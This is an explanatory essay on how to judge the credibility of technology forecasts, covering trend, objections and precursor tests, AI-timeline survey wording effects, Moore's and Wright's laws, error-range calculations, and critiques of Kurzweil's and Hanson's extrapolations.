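# How to judge whether a technology forecast is credible, and what the tests do with sudden breakthroughs

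## What the three tests are and how to prepare a forecast for them

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and techniques people will invent, how well they will perform and when they will arrive. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by the US National Research Council, also includes how fast people adopt them in its definition. The practice is more than a century old, but it became a discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. In 1945 a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded to help the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, read a summary of each other's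 answers and revise their own. Many companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s.

A forecast is a claim about a future technology that a later observation could show to be true or false. Anyone who uses a forecast has to act before that observation is made. For example, a health ministry that waits until it knows whether a new diagnostic device works no longer needs a forecast.

### Credibility and accuracy

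The National Research Council pointed out that nobody can know in advance that a forecast is accurate, unless it states something already known. The Council preferred to judge a forecast by whether people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it, a standard it took from the forecaster John Vanston. But it conceded that the quality of a decision also shows only in retrospect. A reader can examine beforehand how the forecaster arrived at the claim and what evidence supports it.

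A forecast's credibility is how much belief it deserves on the evidence available when the forecaster makes it, whereas its accuracy is whether it comes true. An engineer who has good evidence for giving new batteries a 90% chance of reaching the market on time should still expect one such forecast in ten to fail, and that failure doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. A forecaster who reasons badly can also be right by luck. Knowing the outcome also biases later judgements of credibility. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) warn in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that people come to see past events as inevitable and even misremember their own failed predictions as correct.

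Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, faced the same difficulty in ethics. They wanted ethicists to evaluate technologies that exist mostly as promises, but whether a promise is true becomes clear only later, if ever. So they proposed judging whether a claim is plausible, meaning that a particular audience finds it convincing. Credibility needs a stricter standard, because a press release may convince the public of something any specialist would dismiss. Lucivero and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend comparing the judgements of several audiences to reveal what each takes for granted.

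### The three tests

The running example in *Assessing Expectations* is a chip meant to let men test their fertility at home, which researchers at the University of Twente announced in 2010. As sperm cells flow through a channel past electrodes, each cell briefly changes the electrical resistance, and counting these changes gives the concentration of cells. The forecast for this chip is modest, which makes it a good one to try the tests on.

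In the **trend test**, a reader checks whether the forecast falls within the range that past progress on the same measure makes likely. For the chip, the reader would collect the accuracy of earlier home tests, year by year, and see whether the promised accuracy continues the trend or is far above it.

Under the **objections test**, a reader checks whether the forecast answers the strongest arguments against it. One argument against the chip was that other particles in the fluid would spoil the count. The Twente team answered it by adding tiny balls to the fluid and showing the device could tell them from sperm. Another argument was that concentration is only one sign of fertility, alongside the cells' movement and shape. The team could offer only further research in response.

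Under the **precursor test**, a reader checks whether the principle, demonstration or components that the forecast needs already exist. Here the principle was Ohm's law, and researchers had demonstrated a working count in the laboratory. The compact device with a single-use chip, which a man could use alone at home, did not yet exist.

A test can let through a forecast that turns out wrong, or turn away one that turns out right.

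| | The forecast turns out right | The forecast turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **It passes the test** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **It fails the test** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

Making a test stricter reduces false acceptances but usually adds some false rejections. Which error is worse depends on who is deciding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work, notes that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they give different weight to security risks and the benefits of innovation. It adds that defence planners prepare for attacks they think unlikely. A forecast of low credibility may therefore still deserve a contingency plan if the event it predicts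 would have serious enough consequences.

The table omits that credibility comes in degrees and that many forecasts are probabilities. If a forecaster gives a machine a 50% chance of existing by 2047, the outcome won't settle whether the forecaster was right. Only a large batch of such forecasts can show whether the percentages were accurate.

How much a pass is worth also depends on how many forecasts of that kind come true at all. The past cases with which a reader compares a forecast form its *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader holds a hundred forecasts of one kind, of which ten will prove right. A decent test passes eight of the ten right ones and fails 72 of the 90 wrong ones. Twenty-six forecasts pass, and only eight of those, 31%, come true. The test also throws out two forecasts that would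 have come true. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *a* the share of right forecasts that pass and *b* the share of wrong forecasts that pass, then the chance that a passing forecast comes true is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With the same test and a base rate of one half, the figure climbs from 31% to 80%.

Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues note that people who argue from similar cases rarely justify grouping them, beyond pointing to a general similarity. One partial remedy is a procedure by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, which the National Research Council describes. An administrator defines the situation to be forecast, with advice from experts who are unbiased or whose biases oppose each other. The administrator then recruits at least five experts who know comparable situations. These experts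 list as many analogies as they can before rating how similar each one is and recording how it turned out. The administrator then applies a rule fixed beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated analogy. This makes it harder to choose an analogy to fit an answer already decided on, though the analogies themselves may still be poor.

### Older checklists

The tests have precedents in the checklists that forecasters and their critics drew up for judging predictions. The futurist Andy Hines wrote *A Checklist For Evaluating Forecasts* in 1995, when predictions about the year 2000 were piling up. He first looked at the author's credentials and reputation, and at whether the author was an advocate, an enthusiast or an opponent. He then looked at the method, the assumptions (and whether the author had stated them), the time frame and the specific projections. He also looked for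 the new capabilities that the forecaster expected to become available, and for what he called trigger events, which a reader can watch for later to see whether the forecast is on track.

Starting with the author can expose readers to the halo effect, the tendency to trust someone in other fields because we admire them in one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise readers to judge non-experts' forecasts without knowing who wrote them. If that isn't possible, they suggest imagining a different author, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. A verdict that changes with the imagined author is based on the author's name rather than the forecast.

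John and Lawrence Vanston, of the consultancy Technology Futures, concentrated on the data. In the National Research Council's account of their criteria, a reader of statistics should check:

- whether the figures are current enough for the forecast
- whether they are complete
- what bias their source may have
- whether the way someone gathered them shaped the result
- whether they bear on the forecast at all

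The list for expert opinion is shorter: the experts' qualifications, their bias, and the balance of the panel. The Council added that credible data can still lead to a poor forecast, because the conclusion depends on the method the forecaster applies to them. John Vanston advised looking at a problem from at least two of five "views" of the future. One of these, which treats the future as a logical extension of the past, is the closest thing in the older lists to the trend test.

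Lucivero and colleagues found that public announcements of new technology combine three claims: that the device will work (feasibility), that people will take it up and fit it into their routines (usability), and that it meets a need worth meeting (desirability). Evidence for one claim does not support the others. To judge feasibility, they advise going to the laboratory and the journals, because scientists seeking funding speak more freely about their doubts among colleagues than in a press release. The Twente researchers, for instance, did not regard the chip as accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests, or to give a usable result from one measurement. A device can also fail on usability, which depends on practical questions such as how a man gets the chip, how many times he must repeat the test, and when a gynaecologist should believe the result. On desirability, Lucivero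 and colleagues think forecasters who overestimate what will work also underestimate how much morals may change, because they assume that people will go on valuing what they value now.

Feasibility closely resembles the precursor test, and Hines's interest in assumptions and bias relates to the objections test. But a reader who works through all of these lists will know where to look, not what would count as failing. To know that, the reader needs a forecast stated in a form that can fail.

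### Getting a claim into testable form

Armstrong and colleagues offer the fullest method for preparing a forecast. They wrote about AI, but nothing in the method is specific to AI. They count every falsifiable statement about the future of the field as a prediction, including claims that something will never happen. They open their classification with one such claim, attributed to a Boeing engineer, that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which carried ten people. The first step is to sort the forecast into one of four types. The examples below are theirs.

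| Type | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | An AI will pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people take for a human's) by 2000 | The year goes by and no AI has passed |
| Scenario | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | The AI exists and people keep their jobs |
| Plan | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI | Someone carries out the plan and gets no AI |
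| General statement about the field | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology | Somebody builds one without it |

How long a wrong forecast can go undetected depends on its type. A forecast with a date can be checked once the date passes, but a scenario or a plan cannot be shown to be wrong until somebody fulfils its condition, so its supporters can keep believing it as long as nobody tries.

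The second step is to identify the method the claim depends on. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish six. A causal model derives the outcome from known causes, as physics does. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it; their standard example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in what computer chips can do. The outside view groups the case with similar ones and expects it to go the same way. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Forecasters mix these freely, and the most visible method may not be the one the claim mainly depends on. For example, an expert might expect human-level AI once computers reach a certain power, and use Moore's law to predict the date. The trend only predicts when computers will be that powerful. The assumption that this much power is enough for AI is still the expert's opinion, so the forecast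 can pass the trend test easily and be no more credible than that opinion.

The third step is to extract a version of the forecast that could be shown false. This is hardest with philosophical arguments, and Armstrong and colleagues try it on one of the best known. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Kurt Gödel's work in logic that AI is impossible. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "no proof of this sentence exists". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas held that a human can see that it is true, but that a machine, being a formal system, cannot see this of its own Gödel sentence. His conclusion is very strong, but no experiment can test it, because it puts no limit on what an intelligent machine might do. Armstrong and colleagues find an intuition behind the argument,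 that such sentences cause real trouble for anyone building an AI. From that they draw a weaker prediction: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". This prediction is about machines that someone could build and examine, but it is too loose to score without naming the tasks on which the problem should appear.

Sometimes hardly anything is left after the extraction. Bruce Edmonds used a set of mathematical results to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. As a forecast about AI, this rules out almost nothing, because an algorithm could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

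This step is open to abuse. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer's manual of dirty debating tricks, which opens by advising the reader to broaden an opponent's claim and narrow their own. The aim should be to find the most reasonable version of the forecast that could turn out false, even if the original author would disown it.

The last step is to identify hidden assumptions, including ones the forecaster didn't notice making. Lucas, for example, contrasts formal systems, which are either incomplete or inconsistent, with people, who constantly contradict themselves and still function. But real computer programs, like people, are not perfect reasoners that instantly prove everything provable. Lucas's argument works only if a real program resembles such a reasoner more than it resembles a person. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether it does, but they have found the point on which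 the two sides disagree, which is much narrower than whether AI is possible.

Assumptions are harder to find in an extrapolation, because it contains no argument to take apart. Armstrong and colleagues tentatively propose testing extrapolations by imagining that history had gone a little differently and checking whether the pattern would have survived. For example, the economist Robin Hanson built a model in which humanity has gone through a series of great transformations, including farming and industry, and the spacing between them predicts the date of the next. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, industry might have come much later, and the spacing would have been different. So either the pattern depends on accidents or the usual understanding of history is wrong. Moore's law does better on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. If it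 needs a free market, though, the test has revealed an assumption. The test relies on the reader's own sense of what could easily have happened, so it is better at locating disagreements than at settling them.

These steps generally leave a forecast weaker but more likely to be true, because it covers fewer possible futures or has added conditions. Whoever has to act on the forecast should check whether the weaker version still supports the decision that the original seemed to support.

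### How far a definition can move a date

Changing the wording of a claim can move its timeline by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues, so its timelines rest on expert judgement. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

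An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the researchers' forecasts for the two were 69 years apart, and the gap was not unique to 2023.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
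| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved a year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Someone could therefore have chosen a definition to show that researchers had grown more hopeful about AI, or less hopeful.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a gap of seven decades. If the two phrases describe nearly the same event, at least one of the dates is badly wrong, and readers have reason to treat both as uncertain.

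The form of the question affects the answers even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the year in which the chance of machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their answers put that point 17 years away, while the other half gave the chance for set years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning thousands of such answers into one curve also takes judgement, both in fitting a distribution to each person's answers and in pooling the distributions.

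Readers who know all this can still misread a forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on definitions, yet on the same pages they say the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey question explicitly excluded deployment, so their explanation for the gap, though sensible, is false. They disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft of their report and that researchers checked it.

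The last row of the table comes from the newest round of AI Impacts' survey, which the group has run four times, according to Katja Grace in its methodology *FAQ*. It gathered these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

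The Vanstons' criteria are useful in judging this survey. Its figures were already more than eighteen months old when they were published, which is a long time in this field. The panel is also unbalanced in a known direction, because it consists of people who publish at six academic venues, where the leading AI companies publish less and less. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think people at those companies are probably underrepresented. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of such companies expect AI of this kind within one to four years, so a more balanced panel might well have given a date earlier than 2042. Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when such AI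 will arrive.

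## Checking a forecast against past trends

In the trend test, a reader chooses a measure, a period and a curve, projects the curve forward with an error range, and checks where the forecast falls relative to that range. Suppose a company says its type of battery will cost a tenth of today's price in ten years, and the reader has found twenty years of past prices for that type.

### Carrying out the test

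The past data have to measure the same thing as the forecast, in a unit whose meaning doesn't change over the record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, give electricity as a favourable case, because a kilowatt-hour allows comparison across sources and decades. Television sets are an unfavourable case, because the price per set doesn't reflect how much more a modern set does than an old one. The data also have to come from a reliable source. Vanston (2000), in *Testing the Tea Leaves*, warns about a data set on computer hardware drawn largely from vendors' advertisements. Its compilers argued that the trend would survive if every vendor exaggerated by about the same percentage. A constant exaggeration does change only the level of a trend and not its slope, but if the exaggeration grew over the years, it would account for part of the measured trend.

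The default is to use the whole record. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from samples of four to sixteen years and found that the errors shrank as the samples grew, roughly as expected if the underlying process stays the same. A reader needs a specific reason to drop early years, such as a change in what was driving the trend. Vanston would ask whether the forecaster has analysed those driving forces and whether they will continue. He also considers it unreasonable to project a trend for longer than half the time the data cover. The battery forecast projects ten years ahead from twenty years of prices, which is exactly his limit.

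The usual curve is an exponential, which changes by a fixed percentage each year and makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Other curves may fit the past equally well but lead to absurd predictions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes early attempts to fit world population with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known attempt, by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960, gave that date in its title as Friday, 13 November 2026.

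*Hindcasting* is a better check than how well a curve fits past data. The reader picks a past date, fits the curve only to data from before it, and compares the projections with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) dropped one formula from its comparison because the formula described past costs well but made large, erratic errors on years outside the data it was fitted to. That pattern usually means that a formula has enough adjustable parts to fit the noise.

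The last two steps are to project the curve with an error range and check whether the forecast falls within it. A forecast outside the range isn't necessarily wrong, but the forecaster should explain why it differs. One of Vanston's questions is whether a forecast that departs from established trends gives an adequate rationale.

### Progress with time and progress with production

Gordon Moore of Intel observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. If *c*₀ is the cost at the start and *r* the yearly rate of decline, then after *t* years

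*c* = *c*₀ e^(−*rt*).

Theodore Wright, writing about aeroplanes in 1936, proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made. If *Q* is cumulative production and *Q*₀ its starting value, Wright's law is

*c* = *c*₀ (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*w*),

so that every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cites the Ford Model T as a car whose cost followed the law quite well.

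A buyer can wait for prices to fall if Moore's law holds, but under Wright's law a technology gets cheaper only when someone makes more of it, which is a reason to subsidise early production.

Nagy and colleagues compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. Wright's law gave the best hindcasts. Moore's law was close behind but did somewhat worse over long horizons, and a law based on annual rather than cumulative production did worse over short ones. These differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so how erratic the technology is matters more than which law is used.

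Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws might be so hard to tell apart. If cumulative production *Q* grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then *Q* = *Q*₀ e^(*gt*). Solving this for *t* and substituting into Moore's law gives Wright's law, with *w* = *r*/*g*. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of *w* closely matched Sahal's formula.

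Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of solar panel production at about three years. At that pace, a cost that falls at a rate of 0.10 a year drops by 26% with each doubling. If production began to double every two years, Wright's law would imply that costs fall at a rate of 0.15 a year, while Moore's law would leave the rate at 0.10. The database contained too few changes of this kind to show which law is right. Wright's law is also harder to use, because a forecaster has to predict production before predicting cost.

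Agreement between both laws adds little support to a forecast, because when one is badly wrong, the other probably is too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

### How wide the range should be

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past data and projected the line. That can give odd results at the start. Solar costs had recently risen above their trend, so the projection began with a sudden drop back to it. Farmer and Lafond assume that cost has no tendency to return to an old line. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

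*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K* (the volatility). Each shock changes the cost permanently, and the projection starts from the latest observation.

In the simplest case the shocks are independent of one another and the forecaster knows *K*. A forecast τ years ahead can then go wrong for two reasons. First, future shocks accumulate, and τ of them have a combined variance of *K*²τ. Second, the forecaster estimated the drift from only *m* past yearly changes. The average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and since the projection multiplies the drift by τ, it multiplies this variance by τ². The total variance of the forecast error is therefore

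*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

At Vanston's limit, where τ is half of *m*, uncertainty about the drift adds half as much variance as the shocks do. The two contributions are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. So the formula has no sharp cut-off, but it gives wider error ranges to long projections from short records.

If the battery has a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, the values Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules, then with *m* = 20 and τ = 10 the bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The variance is 0.0225 × 15 = 0.34, and the standard deviation is 0.58. The median change in the logarithm of cost is ten years of drift, or −1, so the median cost is e⁻¹, or 37%, of today's. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the median on the log scale, from 12% to 115% of today's cost. The chance of a fall of at least tenfold is about 1%.

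The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. "Correlated shocks" means that an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

| Assumption | 95% range, as a share of today's cost | Chance of a tenfold fall | Chance that cost rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift known exactly | 15% to 93% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 20 years of data | 12% to 115% | 1% | 4% |
| 5 years of data | 7% to 184% | 6% | 11% |
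| 20 years of data, correlated shocks | 8% to 169% | 5% | 10% |

All four rows assume a known volatility. A forecaster who estimates it from the same twenty years should use Student's *t* instead of the normal distribution. Its fatter tails widen the second row's range to between 11% and 124%.

The last row is the one to use. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies from just five yearly changes at a time, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula implies, but assuming independent shocks made the predicted squared errors too small by about half. Adding a correlation between neighbouring years, with a parameter of 0.63, made the predicted errors match the actual ones. The correlation also widens the forecast range enough to include the battery company's tenfold fall, which lies outside the range if the shocks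 are independent. That fall still has only a one in twenty chance, so the company would need other evidence to show that it is the most likely outcome.

The 0.63 warrants some caution because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors. When they averaged their estimates for individual technologies, they got only 0.25, which predicted errors that were too small. They acknowledge that the correct value probably differs between technologies, but the records are too short to measure it for each one.

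For judging a new technology, a bigger weakness is how the sample was chosen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, based on each technology's full record, including the years they then tried to forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and for decades expert forecasts of that cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. New energy technologies do not all get cheaper. Solar cells also make electricity and came into use at almost the same time as nuclear power, in the 1950s, but the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

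Even among the improving technologies, progress at horizons beyond eleven years was slightly slower than forecast. Other forecasts have underestimated progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of expert judgement with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All of the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so a reader who had used them to check other forecasts would have been inclined to reject the accurate ones. The review also describes a more successful test, in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Every later count up to 2018 fell within the predicted range, although four years is a short test of a trend that had lasted more than four decades.

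Forecasts for fast-improving technologies need wider error ranges, because volatility rose with the speed of improvement across the 53 technologies. The cost of milk production in the United States fell at about 0.02 a year with a volatility of 0.02, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at 0.84 with a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this pattern. Faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or investors in technology may trade risk against return. Someone who applies a slow technology's error range to a fast one will reject too many forecasts.

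### Ceilings, endpoints and substitutes

An error range based on how far a trend has strayed in the past gives little warning of a limit the technology has not yet reached. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The early part looks exponential. The standard S-curve, the logistic, falls below its initial exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% short at a hundredth of the ceiling and 10% short at a tenth. Measurements that scatter by 15% will hide a 10% gap, even though a technology at a tenth of its ceiling can double only a little over three more times. Someone who extends the exponential for ten doublings from there will be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, with hardly any sign of the problem in the data.

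The forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from something other than the data, usually physics or the size of a market. Vanston includes natural limits among the things an extrapolation has to consider. A reader can ask the forecaster what the limit is and how many doublings remain before it. If fewer remain than the forecast needs, the forecast isn't credible, however much past data supports the trend.

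The slope can also depend on which period the forecaster chooses. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last observations, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between the two. Suppose the battery's cost had been falling at a rate of 0.10 a year until a shortage of materials made the last observation 30% higher than it would have been. Measured over twenty years, the rate is now 0.087, and the projected cost in ten years is 42% of the current cost. Measured over the last five years, the rate is 0.048, and the projection is 62%. A forecaster can therefore get a slower trend by starting the record five years ago, or a faster one by ending it just before the shortage. Readers can check for this by repeating the calculation with several start and end dates. If the verdict changes, they should ask why the forecaster chose those dates.

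Finally, a trend in one measure is a poor guide to another. *The real cost of sequencing* discusses Moore's law alongside Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Both describe the same industry, and someone who looked at only one would get a very incomplete idea of where it was heading. The difference is greater between trends in components and trends in what people can do with them. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson remarks that a personal computer's power for its price has doubled every couple of years, yet someone using a word processor notices only a small improvement from one generation to the next.

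*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a forecast that the historian Henry Adams began in 1904. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, and later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His coal data may have been accurate, but they didn't measure human thought.

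### Kurzweil's cascade

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that progress across successive technologies is still exponential. In Fisher and Severini's account, he says that as one technology approaches its ceiling, another that builds on it takes over and improves faster. He describes this pattern as "a cascade of S-curves" and calls the idea the law of accelerating returns.

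The case for it is fairly strong in computing. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes the long exponential trends of the chip industry as several overlaid S-curves, each from a different innovation. It adds that the industry used Moore's law to plan its research, which may help explain why the next innovation tended to arrive on time. Because the trend was partly a schedule that companies worked to, it could falter if they stopped funding the research.

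Kurzweil traces the same law back through human technology, the evolution of brains and the origin of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He also projects it forward to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini report that many critics accuse him of leaving science for a kind of religious argument, because he treats this outcome as the purpose of the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects technology to transform humanity, but only if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible, and he regards neither as guaranteed.

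Armstrong and colleagues object that Kurzweil knows the computer industry from inside but is neither a biologist nor a cosmologist, and they could find no specialist in evolution or cosmology who endorsed his law. They conclude that the grand version is almost certainly wrong and works better as a literary device. But they accept the narrow version about computing, and think its exponential trends deserve more weight than Kurzweil's judgement of how society will use computers.

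Even the narrow version supports fewer forecasts than it seems to. When today's technology is close to its ceiling, the cascade continues only if a successor is ready, and past successions don't show that one is. A forecast that relies on the cascade therefore has to name the successor or at least show that candidates exist, which the precursor test checks. The cascade doesn't support a forecast about one particular device, because computing could keep improving while that device is left behind. Similarly, the battery company can't defend its own chemistry on the grounds that somebody usually invents a better battery, because the better battery may use a different chemistry.

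### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson extrapolated the total output of the human economy. He used estimates covering two million years, most of them inferred from population, and found that three modes of exponential growth fit them well. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting economy and every 909 years in the farming economy. The industrial economy is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition is unfinished and the actual figure is closer to 15. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another transition brings a similar acceleration, output will double every one to two and a half weeks.

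Past data hardly distinguish Hanson's preferred formula from a simpler one he also fitted, which adds four exponentials together. The average error was 1.7% for the preferred formula and 1.8% for the simpler one. The simpler formula gives the next mode a doubling time between two and a half weeks and four years. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could also reflect one continuous acceleration, with no separate modes.

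Hanson tested his model on the past, using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the model is better at predicting growth rates than dates. Its dates for the next transition support this. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets a future date, 2072, by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains before humans existed. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, from December 2000, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

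Whether the forecast passes a trend test depends on the period chosen. Hanson notes in *IEEE Spectrum* that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology left much of a mark on it. An economy that doubles in weeks is far outside any reasonable range for those fifty years, but it is what the pattern of the past two million years would lead one to expect. The longer record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the forecast is about a transition between modes and the record contains only two, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Vanston's rule about half the length of the data doesn't address this problem, because it is based on the number of years rather than the number of transitions.

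### Would the trend have survived a different history?

Armstrong and colleagues propose testing a forecast against imagined histories, which they call a *counterfactual resiliency* check. The reader can imagine different past events behind the trend while keeping the predicted outcome as easy or hard to reach as before, or imagine the outcome being easier or harder to reach while keeping those past events the same. If either is easy to imagine, the trend and the outcome are less tightly connected than the forecast requires.

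Both the past transitions in Hanson's model and the one it forecasts could have happened at different times. Climate or geography could have confined early humans to certain regions and so shifted the dates of hunting and farming. Ancient Greece might have begun a slower industrial revolution. Accidents of modern society could have made human-level AI, which he considers the most likely cause of the next transition, much easier or much harder to build. In any of these cases, someone could still have fitted growth modes to the historical record and forecast a quite different date.

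Hanson's model counts doublings of output rather than years, and he suggests that a new mode of growth may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. A famine or an ice age that slowed the whole economy would then delay the next transition too and leave the pattern intact. But this covers only accidents of that kind. If Europe's coal mattered as much as many historians think, industry depended on something other than the economy's size, and a world without that coal could have gone through several more doublings as a farming economy.

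Kurzweil's grand law is even harder to defend, because it covers the whole history of life. An asteroid impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have caused European society to collapse before the Renaissance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who believes a single law determined the pace of evolution and human history must reject much of what planetary scientists, biologists and historians believe.

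Moore's law passes this test, assuming technological civilisation continued. If one company had failed or nobody had thought of one chip design, others would probably have filled the gap. Armstrong and colleagues add that the trend survived moves to new kinds of hardware, though their example, from transistors to graphics processors, is odd because graphics processors are made of transistors. They also admit that the law seems resilient partly because people don't agree on why it works and so don't know what would break it.

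Another advantage of Moore's law is its long record. At one doubling every two years, the transistor counts from 1970 to 2018 contain about two dozen doublings, and the trend continued through wars, recessions and changes of management. A pattern with only two transitions has not been tested this way, so a reader has to imagine disturbances and guess whether the pattern would have survived them. Where a long record exists, splitting it into parts and hindcasting each one gives better evidence than any thought experiment.

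The check also uses only past data. Moore's law could have held in every plausible version of the past century and still stop next year because transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom. It passes the check whether or not that limit is close, and estimating how many doublings remain requires knowledge of chip physics.

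## Checking whether a forecast answers its critics

Past data rarely show the limit that will end a trend. Usually someone who knows the subject has to point it out. In the objections test, a reader checks whether the forecaster has answered that person's objection or only mentioned it.

### What counts as an answer

Suppose a critic tells the battery company that raw materials make up 15% of the price of its batteries (an invented figure). Unless that cost falls, no improvement in the factory can bring the price down to a tenth of today's. If the company writes in its next report that some analysts worry about materials but the industry has always overcome such problems, it will have mentioned the critic without answering the objection.

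To answer the objection, the company would have to state it in a form the critic would accept, including the 15%. It would then say what must be true for the objection to hold, which is that the materials in each battery will still cost more than a tenth of today's price in ten years. Finally, it would either give evidence against this, such as a working battery that needs half as much of the most expensive metal, or lower its forecast. Suppose the company thinks the critic is 40% likely to be right, and gives itself no chance of success if the critic is right and a 50% chance otherwise. Its forecast should then be 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. If it accepts the 40% but still forecasts 50%, it hasn't answered the objection.

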